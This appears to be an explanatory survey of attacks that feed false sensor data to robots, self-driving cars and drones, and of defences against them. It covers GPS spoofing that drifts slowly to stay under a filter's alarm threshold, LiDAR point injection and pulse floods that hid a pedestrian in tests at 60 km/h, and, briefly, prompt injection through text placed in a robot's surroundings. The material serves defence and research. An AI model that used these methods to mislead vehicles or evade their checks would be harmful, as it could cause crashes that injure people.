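# Sensor spoofing, feed tampering and replay attacks on robots, vehicles and other AI agents

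## What sensor spoofing, feed tampering and replay are

Sensor spoofing, feed tampering and replay attacks are ways to make a machine act on false information about its surroundings or its own position. They can affect any system that acts on sensor readings, including delivery robots, self-driving cars, drones, factory arms and software agents that monitor camera feeds or industrial instruments. The attacker doesn't need to change how the machine makes decisions, because software that works as intended can still take harmful actions when its input is false.

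A delivery robot can illustrate these attacks. *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems* (Alshammari, Luo and Chen, 2024) draws up a general design from 40 commercial models. Such robots find obstacles with cameras, laser scanners, ultrasonic sensors or depth sensors. They work out their position from a map, or from markers and radio beacons on the ceiling. Many also exchange data with lifts, doors and the vendor's cloud service. Suppose one of these robots also crosses an outdoor forecourt, where it relies on satellite positioning.

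If an attacker falsifies a robot's position, the robot's steering can work correctly and still take it to the wrong place. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of threats to four-legged machines, lists four effects of fake satellite signals on robots that depend on GPS: a gradual drift off the route, an overshoot past a waypoint, a wrong turn, and a false arrival. In a false arrival, a delivery robot would stop and release its load to whoever was there. Robots that locate themselves by laser have a similar weakness. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), false laser returns shifted the position estimates of real ground vehicles by more than 4.2 metres.

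If an attacker replaces the robot's live camera feed with a recording of an empty corridor, the robot keeps driving at normal speed towards a person standing in its way, unless another sensor detects the person. An attacker can also add a false obstacle to the robot's data, which makes it brake, take a detour or block a fire exit, or delete a real obstacle, which the robot can then hit.

### The terms

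| Term | What the attacker does | Example on the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor spoofing | Sends a counterfeit physical signal, such as light, radio or sound, so that the sensor reports something false | Imitation satellite signals move the robot's position fix ten metres east |
| Feed tampering | Alters, delays or replaces sensor data after they have become digital | Malicious code deletes a person from the laser scan |
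| Replay attack | Presents genuine data or signals recorded earlier as if they were current | Yesterday's corridor footage hides today's obstruction |
| Delay | Holds genuine data back and delivers them late | The robot brakes for a person where that person stood two seconds ago |
| Jamming | Drowns the sensor in noise, so that it reports nothing usable | The position fix disappears and the robot has only its wheel counts to go on |

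These categories overlap. An attacker who records satellite signals and rebroadcasts them is both replaying and spoofing, while one who loops old video on a network cable is both replaying and tampering. Replay is a separate category because the data are genuine except for their timing, so checking their content reveals nothing wrong. The Stuxnet malware used replay to hide damage to centrifuges from a plant's operators. To detect replay, a defender needs evidence of freshness, meaning that the data were produced just now. Delay causes a milder version of the same problem. If a robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and its data lag by half a second, its actual position is 75 centimetres from the one in the data.

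Jamming differs from the other attacks because it leaves a visible symptom, missing data, whereas a spoofed reading looks legitimate. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of weaknesses in sensor hardware, treats jamming as an attack on availability and spoofing as an attack on integrity.

Papers use these terms differently. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, avoid the word "spoofing" because it already has several meanings. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, group spoofing and jamming under "sensor attacks".

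### What does not count

A sensor attack makes a sensor's output differ from the physical quantity it measures. People often confuse such attacks with objects or stickers placed in the scene, which the sensor reports correctly. A laser scanner has been spoofed if it reports a surface three metres away where the space is empty, but not if someone has put a cardboard box there, whatever their reason. A patterned patch on a road sign may cause a vision model to misread the sign, but the camera has reported the patch's colours correctly. Xiao and colleagues leave such patches out of their review because they exploit no flaw in the sensor. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen draw a similar line using a thermometer heated with an open flame. The flame changes the temperature the thermometer measures, so the reading is accurate even if it misleads.

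The distinction affects which defenses work, because a signed camera feed with a verified timestamp will still show a sticker, and a second camera will show it too. The defense has to come from the perception model or from knowledge about the scene.

Prompt injection, in which text from the surroundings overrides the operator's orders, can also be confused with a sensor attack. Robots increasingly run on models that take instructions in ordinary language, so a model might follow an instruction written on a placard. In that case, the camera has worked correctly. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates prompt injection, manipulation of the physical scene and classical sensor attacks because each breaks a different assumption. An attacker can combine them, for instance by inserting the text into a tampered video feed.

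### From physical signal to motor command

Following one measurement through the system helps show where false data can enter. Suppose a person steps out three metres ahead of the robot. The robot's laser scanner emits a pulse of light, and the reflection returns about 20 nanoseconds later.

The reflection first reaches the transducer, the part of the sensor that turns a physical stimulus into an electrical signal. That signal is weak and noisy, so a conditioning circuit amplifies and filters it, then converts it into numbers. A communication interface passes the numbers on. Xiao and colleagues find these parts, along with a power supply, in nearly all modern sensors.

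Device drivers and low-level buses then usually carry the numbers from the hardware to the operating system, and middleware (software that passes messages between programs) carries them on to the algorithms (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From bits to atoms*). Some data also travel over a network to and from a cloud service.

Perception then turns the raw numbers into statements about the world, here "person, three metres ahead". In parallel, localisation estimates the robot's position and heading. Both can use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into a single estimate. The robot might combine the laser scan with the camera image to decide whether the object is a person, and wheel counts with satellite fixes to estimate its own position. The combined estimate is normally better than one from any single sensor, because the errors of different sensors partly cancel out.

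Planning then selects an action, such as slowing down and passing on the left, and control converts it into motor commands. The robot moves, its sensors measure the new situation, and the cycle starts again.

The steps between sensing and movement vary by machine. Self-driving cars add steps that track other road users and predict their movements, according to *SoK*, a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Drones depend heavily on motion sensors to stay level. Their innermost control loop may run 400 times a second, so a false motion reading can reach the motors within milliseconds, whereas a false position passes through route planning first. Some newer robots have no separate middle stages because they use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large AI model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

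### Three places where a falsehood can enter

An attacker can intervene before the sensor by imitating the signals it is built to receive, such as satellite broadcasts or laser reflections. The sensor works correctly but measures a counterfeit signal. *Sensor Security* (2022) attributes this weakness to the lack of encryption in analogue signals from the environment, which leaves a sensor unable to tell a legitimate input from a fake one. The controller that receives the reading cannot authenticate it either.

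**Inside the sensor.** The false reading starts in the transducer or its wiring, usually because the hardware responds to something it wasn't designed to measure. Microphones pick up ultrasound, and their circuits can turn it into apparent speech. Sound at the right pitch shakes the moving parts of a gyroscope, making it register a rotation that never happened. Radio interference can induce a voltage in the wire that leads to the digitiser. Some of these attacks are much more practical than others. Xiao and colleagues cite a laser attack on microphones that worked from 25 metres, but describe radio interference as generally short-range and dependent on bulky, expensive equipment.

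An attacker with access to the supply chain can also hide malicious circuits in the sensor itself. *SenTrojan* (2026) examines such circuits, which make a previously resistant model respond to a chosen physical trigger. Buyers therefore can't rely on a laboratory test of a clean sample to rule out a malicious circuit in the unit they receive.

**After digitisation**, the measurement is data, and the attacker needs access to a bus, a driver, a program or a network. Li and colleagues mention one attack that intercepts camera images before the operating system processes them. Alshammari and colleagues examined the app that runs on one commercial delivery robot, found no check against modified code, and altered the app's user interface. They did not falsify sensor data, but the missing check would also help someone who wanted to.

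Cryptography protects sensor data only after it has been digitised. A digital signature is a short code that the sender computes from the data and a secret key. If anyone changes a single digit on the way, the code no longer matches and the receiver can reject the message. But if a counterfeit laser pulse has already produced a false distance, the sensor will sign that distance and the signature will be valid. Encryption has the same limit, and on its own it only hides the data from eavesdroppers.

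Putting everything on one chip does not solve this. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that acoustic attacks work even on gyroscopes and accelerometers built as sealed digital components, because the sound acts on the mechanism before the chip produces any data. Satellite positioning is a partial exception, because its signal is itself a message, which the satellite's operator can sign. But a recorded message keeps its valid signature, so the signature alone does not show that the message is new. The sender also has to include something that changes, such as a counter or the time, and the receiver has to check it.

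### Predictions, residuals and alarms

Since cryptography cannot authenticate the physical measurement, many defences check whether a reading is plausible. A moving machine can use the commands it has given and how its wheels have turned to predict roughly what each sensor should report next. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the residual. Small residuals are normal, but a large one means that the sensor, the prediction or both are wrong.

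Suppose that the delivery robot was 20 metres along its route a second ago and is travelling at one metre per second. It predicts that it is now at 21 metres, but the satellite receiver reports 23, so the residual is two metres. Because wheels slip and satellite fixes wander, the robot should settle on a position between the two figures, closer to the more reliable one.

The Kalman filter, the standard tool for this job, calculates how much closer. It expresses the reliability of each figure as a variance, the square of its typical error. Pei, Biswas and colleagues (2019), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, show that the best weight for the new reading, called the gain *K*, is

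*K* = variance of prediction ÷ (variance of prediction + variance of reading)

and that the new estimate is the prediction plus *K* times the residual. If the prediction has a typical error of one metre and the satellite fix one of two metres, the variances are 1 and 4, and *K* is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. The robot's new estimate is 21 + 0.2 × 2 = 21.4 metres. The variance of that estimate is 0.8, slightly better than the prediction alone. Real machines do the same calculation for position, speed, heading and other quantities together.

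The robot also uses the variances to calculate how large a residual to expect. They add up to 5, so the typical residual is the square root of 5, about 2.2 metres. An engineer might set the alarm threshold at three times that, or 6.7 metres. The two-metre residual is well below the threshold, so the robot accepts the fix. If the receiver reported 31 metres, the residual would be ten metres and the robot would reject the fix.

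Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker introduce larger errors without being detected. If residuals in the absence of an attack follow a bell curve, about one in 370 will exceed three times the typical size by chance, which at one reading per second means a false alarm about every six minutes. *EKF Failsafe*, from the manual for the widely used open-source autopilot ArduPilot, describes the same tradeoff in flight. The autopilot reacts when two of three consistency scores, for compass, position and velocity, stay above the threshold for a full second. If the threshold is low, the drone may land itself during an aggressive manoeuvre, but if it is high, the drone flies further off course before the autopilot reacts. In the manual's example, the alarm was set off without an attacker, by interference that probably came from a nearby radio tower.

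An attacker can also stay below the alarm threshold by shifting the false position slowly. If the false satellite position moves an extra 20 centimetres ahead of the true one every second, the residual for the robot with *K* at 0.2 climbs to one metre and stays there, apart from ordinary noise, far below the alarm threshold of 6.7 metres. After a minute the robot's estimate is about 11 metres ahead of its true position, so it will stop about 11 metres short of the door. The filter offers no protection here because it assumes, as Pei and colleagues state, that the instruments have no systematic error. A deliberate bias therefore accumulates instead of averaging out over time as random errors do. The attack shows up in the average of the residuals, which is close to zero without spoofing, but a detector that checks one reading at a time will miss it.

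A machine can reject bad readings only for a limited time. A prediction based on motion sensors alone gets worse every second, so the machine eventually has to accept outside information again. If the prediction and the satellite position disagree for long enough, usually about seven seconds, ArduPilot resets its estimate to the satellite position. That is reasonable after a fault in the motion sensors but dangerous if the satellite position is counterfeit.

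The comparison also requires a trustworthy starting point. PX4, another open-source autopilot, has a mode that avoids such resets while other sources of position or speed remain available. According to its documentation, however, the system cannot detect false satellite data at start-up, because it has nothing to compare them with. The operator has to notice that the map shows the drone in the wrong place and correct the position by hand.

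## Tracing a false reading through to a harmful action

A false reading does harm only if it survives every stage between the sensor and the motors. The object detector may ignore it, the other sensors may outweigh it, or it may concern something that has no bearing on the route. Before choosing any defences, a defender has to work out which errors could get all the way through. The work has four steps:

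1. List every input that the machine acts on.
2. For each input, identify who could falsify it and from where.
3. Find the decisions that depend on it, including those that depend on it through another module.
4. Write down what must hold at each stage for the error to survive.

### Inputs, attackers and decisions

An inventory of vulnerable sensors needs to include more than cameras and laser scanners. *Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software to Low-Level Sensor Cyber Attacks* (2025) examines a car's steering angle sensor, which is easy to overlook but whose errors can reach the software that makes driving decisions. The delivery robot's wheel counters are just as easy to overlook. The robot checks its satellite fixes against them, so false wheel counts would weaken the residual alarm as well.

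For the second step, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three attacker positions. An attacker outside the vehicle can change the surroundings or interfere with the sensors. One with malware on the running system can replace the data before the model receives them, and one with access to the training data can corrupt the model in advance. The outside position is the easiest to obtain. Many of the 21 papers reviewed never state the position they assume, so it is hard to judge whether the attack is realistic.

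An attack usually affects several components, so it helps to record where it started. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies each attack by the first boundary that the attacker directly compromises and treats everything after it as propagation. If false laser returns shift a robot's estimate of its position and the robot then takes a wrong turn, the entry point is the scanner. A defender who recorded the incident as a navigation failure might spend the budget on the route planner instead of protecting the scanner.

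For the delivery robot, the beginning of such an inventory might look like this:

| Input | Who could falsify it | Decisions that depend on it | What must hold for the error to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | Anyone within radio range | Route, arrival, release of the load | The false position drifts too slowly to trigger the residual alarm |
| Laser scan | Someone with a line of sight to the scanner, or malware on the robot | Braking, detours, indoor position | The camera and ultrasonic sensors carry less weight |
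| Camera feed | Someone who can shine light into the lens, or malware on the robot or network | Recognising people, reading ceiling markers | No other sensor detects the same person or marker |
| Wheel counts | Someone with access to the wiring or software | Speed, position, the check on satellite fixes | Other sources of position are missing or carry less weight |
| Messages from lifts and doors | Someone on the building's network or in the vendor's cloud service | Entering a lift, passing a doorway | The robot moves without checking that the way is clear |

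The last column depends heavily on how many stages the machine has. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes attacks on small robot cars that had almost none. A single camera fed a neural network, the network picked a point on the track to steer towards, and a simple controller turned that point into wheel movements. The cars had no second sensor and did not compare one frame with the next. When the researchers changed the network's output on its way to the controller, the steering went off by a large and steady amount, but processing time and frame rate hardly changed, so a monitor that watched only the computer's performance would have missed the attack.

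### The System Error Propagation Graph

For machines with more stages, Zhang and colleagues offer a way to write down the fourth step. They reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and from these built a diagram they call the System Error Propagation Graph, which has three types of node. An attack node is the earliest thing the attacker controls, such as a counterfeit satellite signal. An error node is a false state inside the machine, such as a detected car that does not exist. An impact node is a physical outcome, such as braking, a collision or leaving the road.

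Arrows connect the nodes, and an arrow can have a condition. In one path for satellite spoofing, a counterfeit signal causes a wrong satellite fix, which leads to a wrong position estimate, then a planning error, and finally the vehicle leaving the road. The arrow from the fix to the position estimate holds only if satellite positioning dominates the sensor fusion. Other conditions describe the scene, such as a traffic light ahead. The rules allow an arrow only where the next module uses the corrupted information.

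The remaining conditions concern the error itself, which the graph describes with a handful of attributes:

- **Precision** is how exactly the attacker controls the false reading. It counts as high only if researchers have shown that an attacker can produce a chosen result, such as a particular displacement. Weather, lighting or anything else outside the attacker's control caps it at medium.
- **Continuity** is how many successive readings the attacker can falsify. A one-off success counts as low, and an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames can't rate above medium.
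- **Intensity** is the size of the error, such as the number of metres by which a position is wrong.
- **Distance** is how far from the machine the false event appears. An arrow to braking or collision requires it to be close.

Two further attributes record whether the victim and the false object are moving. An error's attributes carry over to the next error unless a module changes them, and some modules make the attacker's job easier. For example, a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, continues to track an object through a few missed frames, so it can raise continuity from medium to high.

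### A fake car, near and far

The LiDAR case in the review illustrates these conditions. Suppose an attacker wants a self-driving car to brake hard on an open road, and sends its LiDAR fake laser returns that imitate another car. The attacker could make the fake car appear just ahead or, less obviously, place it farther away and have it drift sideways so that the software predicts it will cut in.

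| Step | Fake car just ahead | Fake car farther away, drifting sideways |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR detects a car | Hard to achieve: needs dense, exact points across a wide angle | Easier: a real car at that distance returns few points |
| Sensor fusion keeps it | Holds only if LiDAR outweighs the camera | The same |
| Tracker follows it | The false car must last for several frames | Needs at least medium continuity, which the tracker can raise to high |
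| Predictor extends its path | Not needed | Needs high continuity, and enough precision for the drift to resemble a lane change |
| Planner brakes | Holds, because the obstacle is already close | Holds if the predicted path ends close to the car |

Geometry explains the first row. A car 1.8 metres wide fills about 7 degrees of the scan at 15 metres and about 20 degrees at 5 metres. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), the researchers' improved equipment could place false points across 8 degrees, and only at distances of more than 10 metres. Attack equipment has advanced since then, but faking a nearby car still takes more points, in more exact positions, than faking a distant one. When the researchers fed their false points to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, its detector did not register an obstacle, so the error went no further.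 The attack needed points arranged specifically to fool that detector.

The distant false car never has to come near the real one. It only has to move so that the software predicts it will, but this requires the attacker to control its motion more precisely and continuously. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that spoofing from outside requires precise aim, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor, and is therefore hard to keep up against a moving vehicle. Malicious code inside the LiDAR would not have these difficulties, so an attack that is implausible from the roadside can be practical for someone who has compromised the sensor.

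The prediction step in real software may also stop a false reading from leading to a harmful action. Apollo uses its neural predictor, a kind that researchers have shown how to fool, only for objects that are close and on roads without clear lane markings. Otherwise, the markings largely determine the forecast. On a well-marked road, Apollo would probably predict that a distant fake car drifting a little will stay in its lane, and the real car would carry on. An analyst therefore has to trace the path through the software that the machine actually runs, because someone working from a generic diagram of detector, tracker and predictor would have concluded that the attack succeeds.

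### Errors that die out

Researchers have rarely tested attacks on systems that use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Zhang and colleagues count 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which were tested on such systems. An object deleted from the laser data may still be visible to the camera, so the other 55 results are weak evidence of how an attack would affect a machine that has both. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, found the same imbalance in 48 studies of attacks on perception.

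Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, however, reviewed 21 papers that tested attacks on complete driving systems. Fused and single-sensor systems appear about equally often in these papers, and attacks succeeded against both. But most of the tests used simulators, and almost every attack on a fused system assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Fusion does not rule out an attack, but a defender can reasonably discount results from a lone sensor until someone repeats them with the other sensors running.

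Trackers also stop many errors, because they typically accept a new object only after detecting it in several frames and drop a missing one only after a longer gap. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses common settings of 6 and 60 frames for a camera that records 30 frames per second. If an attack works in 90% of frames and each frame is independent, the chance of inventing an object for 6 frames in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53%, while the chance of hiding one for 60 frames in a row is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Even a 98% success rate per frame raises the chance of hiding an object only to 30%. These figures are rough because real failures come in clusters, but they show why making an object disappear is usually harder than making one appear.

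A precise attack can work with far fewer consecutive frames. Jia and colleagues made a tracker give a car a false velocity by slightly shifting the car's detected outline in a chosen direction, rather than erasing the car from the camera image. On 20 video clips, the attack needed only two or three frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that ignored the tracker succeeded at most 25% of the time. A defender who relies on the 60-frame figure is assuming that the attacker will use the cruder method of erasing the car.

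A false or missing detection passes through the same later stages whatever caused it, so studies of road signs altered with stickers are also relevant to sensor spoofing. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured how well published attacks hid a stop sign from detectors, then put those detection rates into a driving simulator. The best attack hid the sign 71% of the time, yet the simulated car never ran the stop sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour. The attacks were weakest at the distances that mattered, and the car was already tracking the sign before it had to brake. When the researchers redesigned the attacks with the whole system in mind, the rate of violations went up by around 70%, so the first result did not show that the car could withstand other attacks.

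The commercial cars in a later test remembered signs for longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle on four car models and found no effect in 28, although one function failed every time. Many such systems remember a sign until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas one success is enough to add a fake sign. This memory is a good defence against hiding signs but makes it easier to add fake ones, so whether a designer should want it depends on which error would do more damage.

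Some software filters out errors for reasons unrelated to security. Detection is noisy, so Apollo smooths the paths of objects before predicting where they will go, and it may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. Zhang and colleagues describe a published attack in which small errors in the outline of a parked car made a predictor forecast that the car would pull out. Apollo would make no prediction for a parked car, so the attack would fail.

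### Errors that spread

Position errors have different effects because many modules use the machine's estimate of where it is. The software uses that estimate to place other vehicles on its map, so an error in it puts them all in the wrong place too. Zhang and colleagues tested this on nuScenes, a public set of recordings from real drives. They added errors of less than a metre to the car's own position, and in one case the predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, even though the detector and tracker had worked correctly. This was one illustrative case on recorded data, so it does not establish how often such an error would lead to a crash.

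There is little other evidence. None of the 21 papers that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed attacked a learned localisation module at the level of the whole system. They suggest this may be because such modules are hard to simulate faithfully. In the inventory, the row for any source of position should therefore list every module that uses the result, not only the route planner.

An error that looks minor can also remove information that later stages need. In another experiment on the same recordings, Zhang and colleagues made the label of a nearby car switch to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's history. The predictor then had less than half a second of movement data, so it made no forecast for the vehicle. This attack can be less precise and less continuous than one that erases the car.

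A fake obstacle directly ahead affects braking on almost any road, but many other errors matter only in particular situations. A misread sign matters only where the sign would change what the car does, and a late detection matters only at certain relative speeds. To exploit errors like these, an attacker has to find or arrange a scene where they matter. A defender can run the most demanding checks in the places where the machine is most exposed, such as junctions.

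### How far to trust the graph

Zhang and colleagues asked 15 specialists in autonomous vehicle security to review their method. Each specialist judged the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. On each of six aspects of correctness, including the paths and their conditions, at least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct. Only eight of the 15 (53%) found that the graph sufficiently represented uncertainty about whether an attack will succeed, the lowest score in the review. The review covered 13 of 38 attack categories. It supports the claim that the graphs reflect what the papers report, but nobody tested whether the graphs predict what happens on a real vehicle.

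The low score matches a real weakness in the graph. Its attributes are mostly rated low, medium or high, and it gives no way to combine five uncertain steps into one probability. This can mislead, because an attack that works in just over 90% of frames can qualify as high in continuity, which is enough for a deletion attack to advance through the graph. By the arithmetic above, a tracker that waits 60 frames would almost always defeat that attack. Where an important path depends on a label like this, the defender should replace it with the machine's own numbers: how many frames its tracker waits, how much weight its fusion gives each sensor, and the distance it needs to brake.

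The graph also runs in one direction, from attack to impact, but a real machine senses again after it moves. Liu and colleagues note that a small error at one step can change the next observation and grow over time. Zhang and colleagues record this feedback only as a text note on the diagram.

Of the 15 specialists, 11 thought an expert could draw a graph for a familiar paper in less than an hour. Language models can prepare a first draft. Zhang and colleagues tested this and judged about two thirds of the drafts to be free of structural errors. Several of the faulty drafts included a cross-check against a camera that the attacked system did not have. This mistake is especially worth checking for, because it makes a system look safer than it is.

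A larger gap is that the graph leaves out end-to-end systems, in which one model turns sensor data directly into driving commands, and robots that run on large foundation models. End-to-end models were the second most common target in the review by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues. Liu and colleagues observe that in a VLA model, the estimate of the surroundings and the plan may never appear in a form that anyone can inspect. The graph's conditions then have nothing to attach to. The first three steps of the procedure still work for such a machine, but for the fourth, the defender has to falsify the inputs and watch what the machine does. *AD2*, by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, took this approach with end-to-end driving agents in a simulator, blurring the camera images, distorting them with simulated electromagnetic interference and adding ghost objects while the agents were driving.

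## Protecting LiDAR, radar and cameras from injected signals

False readings are easiest to stop at the sensor, before they reach the rest of the software. How well this works depends on how the sensor measures. LiDAR and radar send out a signal and analyse its echo, so they can vary the signal in ways an attacker can't predict and reject echoes that don't match. A camera only collects incoming light, so it can't make this check.

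### How LiDAR measures distance

A LiDAR fires a short pulse of infrared laser light and times its return. The light has to travel out and back, so

distance = speed of light × travel time ÷ 2

A LiDAR sensor times the round trip of light pulses sent in thousands of directions and assembles the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots. An error of 6.7 nanoseconds in the travel time moves a point by one metre.

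A LiDAR sensor treats any pulse of the right wavelength as its own reflection if the pulse arrives while the receiver is active. If several pulses arrive, the processor generally keeps the strongest. A laser aimed straight at the sensor can easily be brighter than the light scattered back from a coat or a car door, so the sensor reports the attacker's pulse and discards the real reflection.

Attackers can use this weakness to add false points, remove real ones or disturb localisation. Each attack requires different knowledge of the sensor, so a feature that stops one may have no effect on another.

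### Adding false points

To make a false car appear in a chosen place, the attacker has to know where the LiDAR is pointing and when it will fire. Older LiDARs repeat a fixed cycle, so an attacker who picks up a few of their pulses can predict the rest. An attacker who can't predict the pulses can only catch one and send it back. The copy always arrives later than a reflection from the attacker's equipment would, so the false object can't appear closer than that equipment.

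The 2019 attack on Apollo's detector, described above, depended on this kind of prediction. Once the researchers had optimised the arrangement of their false points, the attack worked about 75% of the time, according to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020). The number of false points was still small, and *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported a stable maximum of 200. The 2019 attack and this later study both used the Velodyne VLP-16 sensor, which has a fixed firing pattern.

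Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine LiDARs from two generations. With better equipment, they could replace about 7,000 points, or 99% of those across 83 degrees of the scan, but only on sensors with predictable timing. Many newer LiDARs randomly vary the timing of each shot. If a sensor shifts each shot by up to 500 nanoseconds, the false point from a pulse sent on a fixed schedule can appear anywhere within a 75-metre span. The false points then scatter in depth, so they no longer form the shape of a car.

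Random timing is therefore a strong defence against false objects, although manufacturers introduced it to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. A buyer can't assume that the amount of randomness was chosen to stop attackers. The attack also remains practical on the many older sensors still in use.

### Removing real objects

Making an object disappear takes less precision. The attacker floods the LiDAR with pulses at a much higher rate than the sensor fires its own, so nearly every measurement picks up one of them. The points belonging to a pedestrian then jump to random distances. An object detector picks out compact shapes and discards scattered points, so it may report a clear road. This report classes the attack as jamming, but it can be as dangerous as spoofing.

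Random timing doesn't help against the flood, because the attacker doesn't need to know when the sensor fires. In the 2023 tests, the flood removed almost all points across 80 degrees and hid five cars from a detector. It worked on both older and newer LiDARs, with one important exception.

The exception was sensors with pulse fingerprinting, against which the flood succeeded only 2.1% of the time. These sensors appear to send two pulses per measurement, separated by a randomly changing interval, and to accept an echo only if its two pulses are the same interval apart. This description rests on researchers' measurements because manufacturers don't publish the details.

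A flood can still pass the check by accident, if two of its pulses happen to be the right distance apart. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, express the chance as

chance of passing = tolerance ÷ spacing of the attack pulses

up to a maximum of 1. The tolerance is the timing error that the sensor allows. If a sensor allows an error of 20 nanoseconds and the attack pulses are 400 nanoseconds apart, a false echo passes 5% of the time. If the pulses are 20 nanoseconds apart, it always passes.

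Heat had limited how rapidly attackers could fire laser pulses at a LiDAR. A laser that fires too often overheats and dims, and its pulses become too weak to override the real reflection. One attack avoided overheating by firing only while the LiDAR was scanning the object to be hidden, which left the laser time to cool. The attacker needed only a rough idea of the scan's position, so random variation in the timing of individual LiDAR pulses didn't stop the attack.

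The researchers first tested the new attack on stationary sensors. The older, continuous flood never removed more than about 20% of the points from two fingerprinted models, the Hesai AT128 and XT32. The new version removed 100% from the AT128 and 96% from the XT32. It also hid a real car, parked 12 metres from the XT32, from Apollo's detector 98% of the time over 15 seconds. The older flood already worked on a third fingerprinted model, the Livox Mid-360, and the researchers suspect that this sensor's tolerance is too loose. A data sheet that lists pulse fingerprinting is therefore a poor guide to how well a LiDAR resists point removal.

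The fingerprint still limits the attacker. On the XT32, widening the attacked area from 20 to 60 degrees cut the share of removed points from 96% to 38%, because the laser had less time to cool. On the AT128, the share fell only to 90%. A tighter tolerance would force the attacker to fire even faster. A longer code, with more pulses per measurement, would be harder to match by chance, but the extra light could endanger people's eyes. Splitting the same amount of light among more pulses would shorten the sensor's range.

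### The tests at 60 km/h

Until 2025, researchers had attacked LiDARs only in the laboratory or at walking pace. An aiming error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 metres off target at 100 metres. Sato and colleagues built a system that found the LiDAR by the infrared light it emits and tracked it automatically, with a beam wide enough to cover small aiming errors. A vehicle can't easily hide from such a system, since its LiDAR has to emit light to work.

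The researchers placed the system beside a private test road, two metres from the lane, with a pedestrian standing ten metres from it. A car with a roof-mounted LiDAR approached from up to 110 metres away, at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The table gives the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian, with and without the attack at 60 km/h. The Livox Horizon is a newer LiDAR but isn't one of the three they identified as fingerprinted.

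| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

With the Horizon, the pedestrian was detected every time between 10 and 40 metres when there was no attack, but almost never under attack until the car was within 20 metres. Sato and colleagues give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres, not counting reaction time, so a car relying on this sensor alone at that speed would not have had room to stop.

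The fingerprinted AT128 is harder to judge. The attack worked every time beyond 40 metres, but it had no measurable effect between 20 and 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. At 60 km/h, a car that first detects the pedestrian at 30 metres has ten metres, or 0.6 seconds, before it must brake. The researchers blame the weaker results at close range on their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light, and they expect better equipment to fix this. Each of these figures rests on few measurements, because there were only four runs per speed and the car crosses each ten-metre stretch so quickly.

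A person was driving the car in these tests. In separate tests at much lower speeds, the researchers attacked a self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and used an older LiDAR with a fixed firing pattern. At up to 5 km/h, the vehicle drove into an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. At 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. In a 60 km/h test with a human driver and the same LiDAR model, the attack placed more than 1,000 false points 20 to 30 metres in front of the car.

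Together, the tests show that an attacker can hide a pedestrian from a LiDAR at city speeds, and that software that relies on the LiDAR can then cause a crash. They don't show that a commercial robotaxi would crash at 60 km/h, because it has other sensors and may have its own defences. The aiming system also depended on the road being flat and straight and the LiDAR's height being known.

### Recovering what the flood hides

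A flood should be fairly easy to detect because it leaves a distinctive block of points at random distances. Sato and colleagues suggest measuring how disordered the points are. However, detecting a flood doesn't restore the points it replaced, such as those showing a pedestrian. Ordinary noise filters can't restore them either, though they can delete the scattered points.

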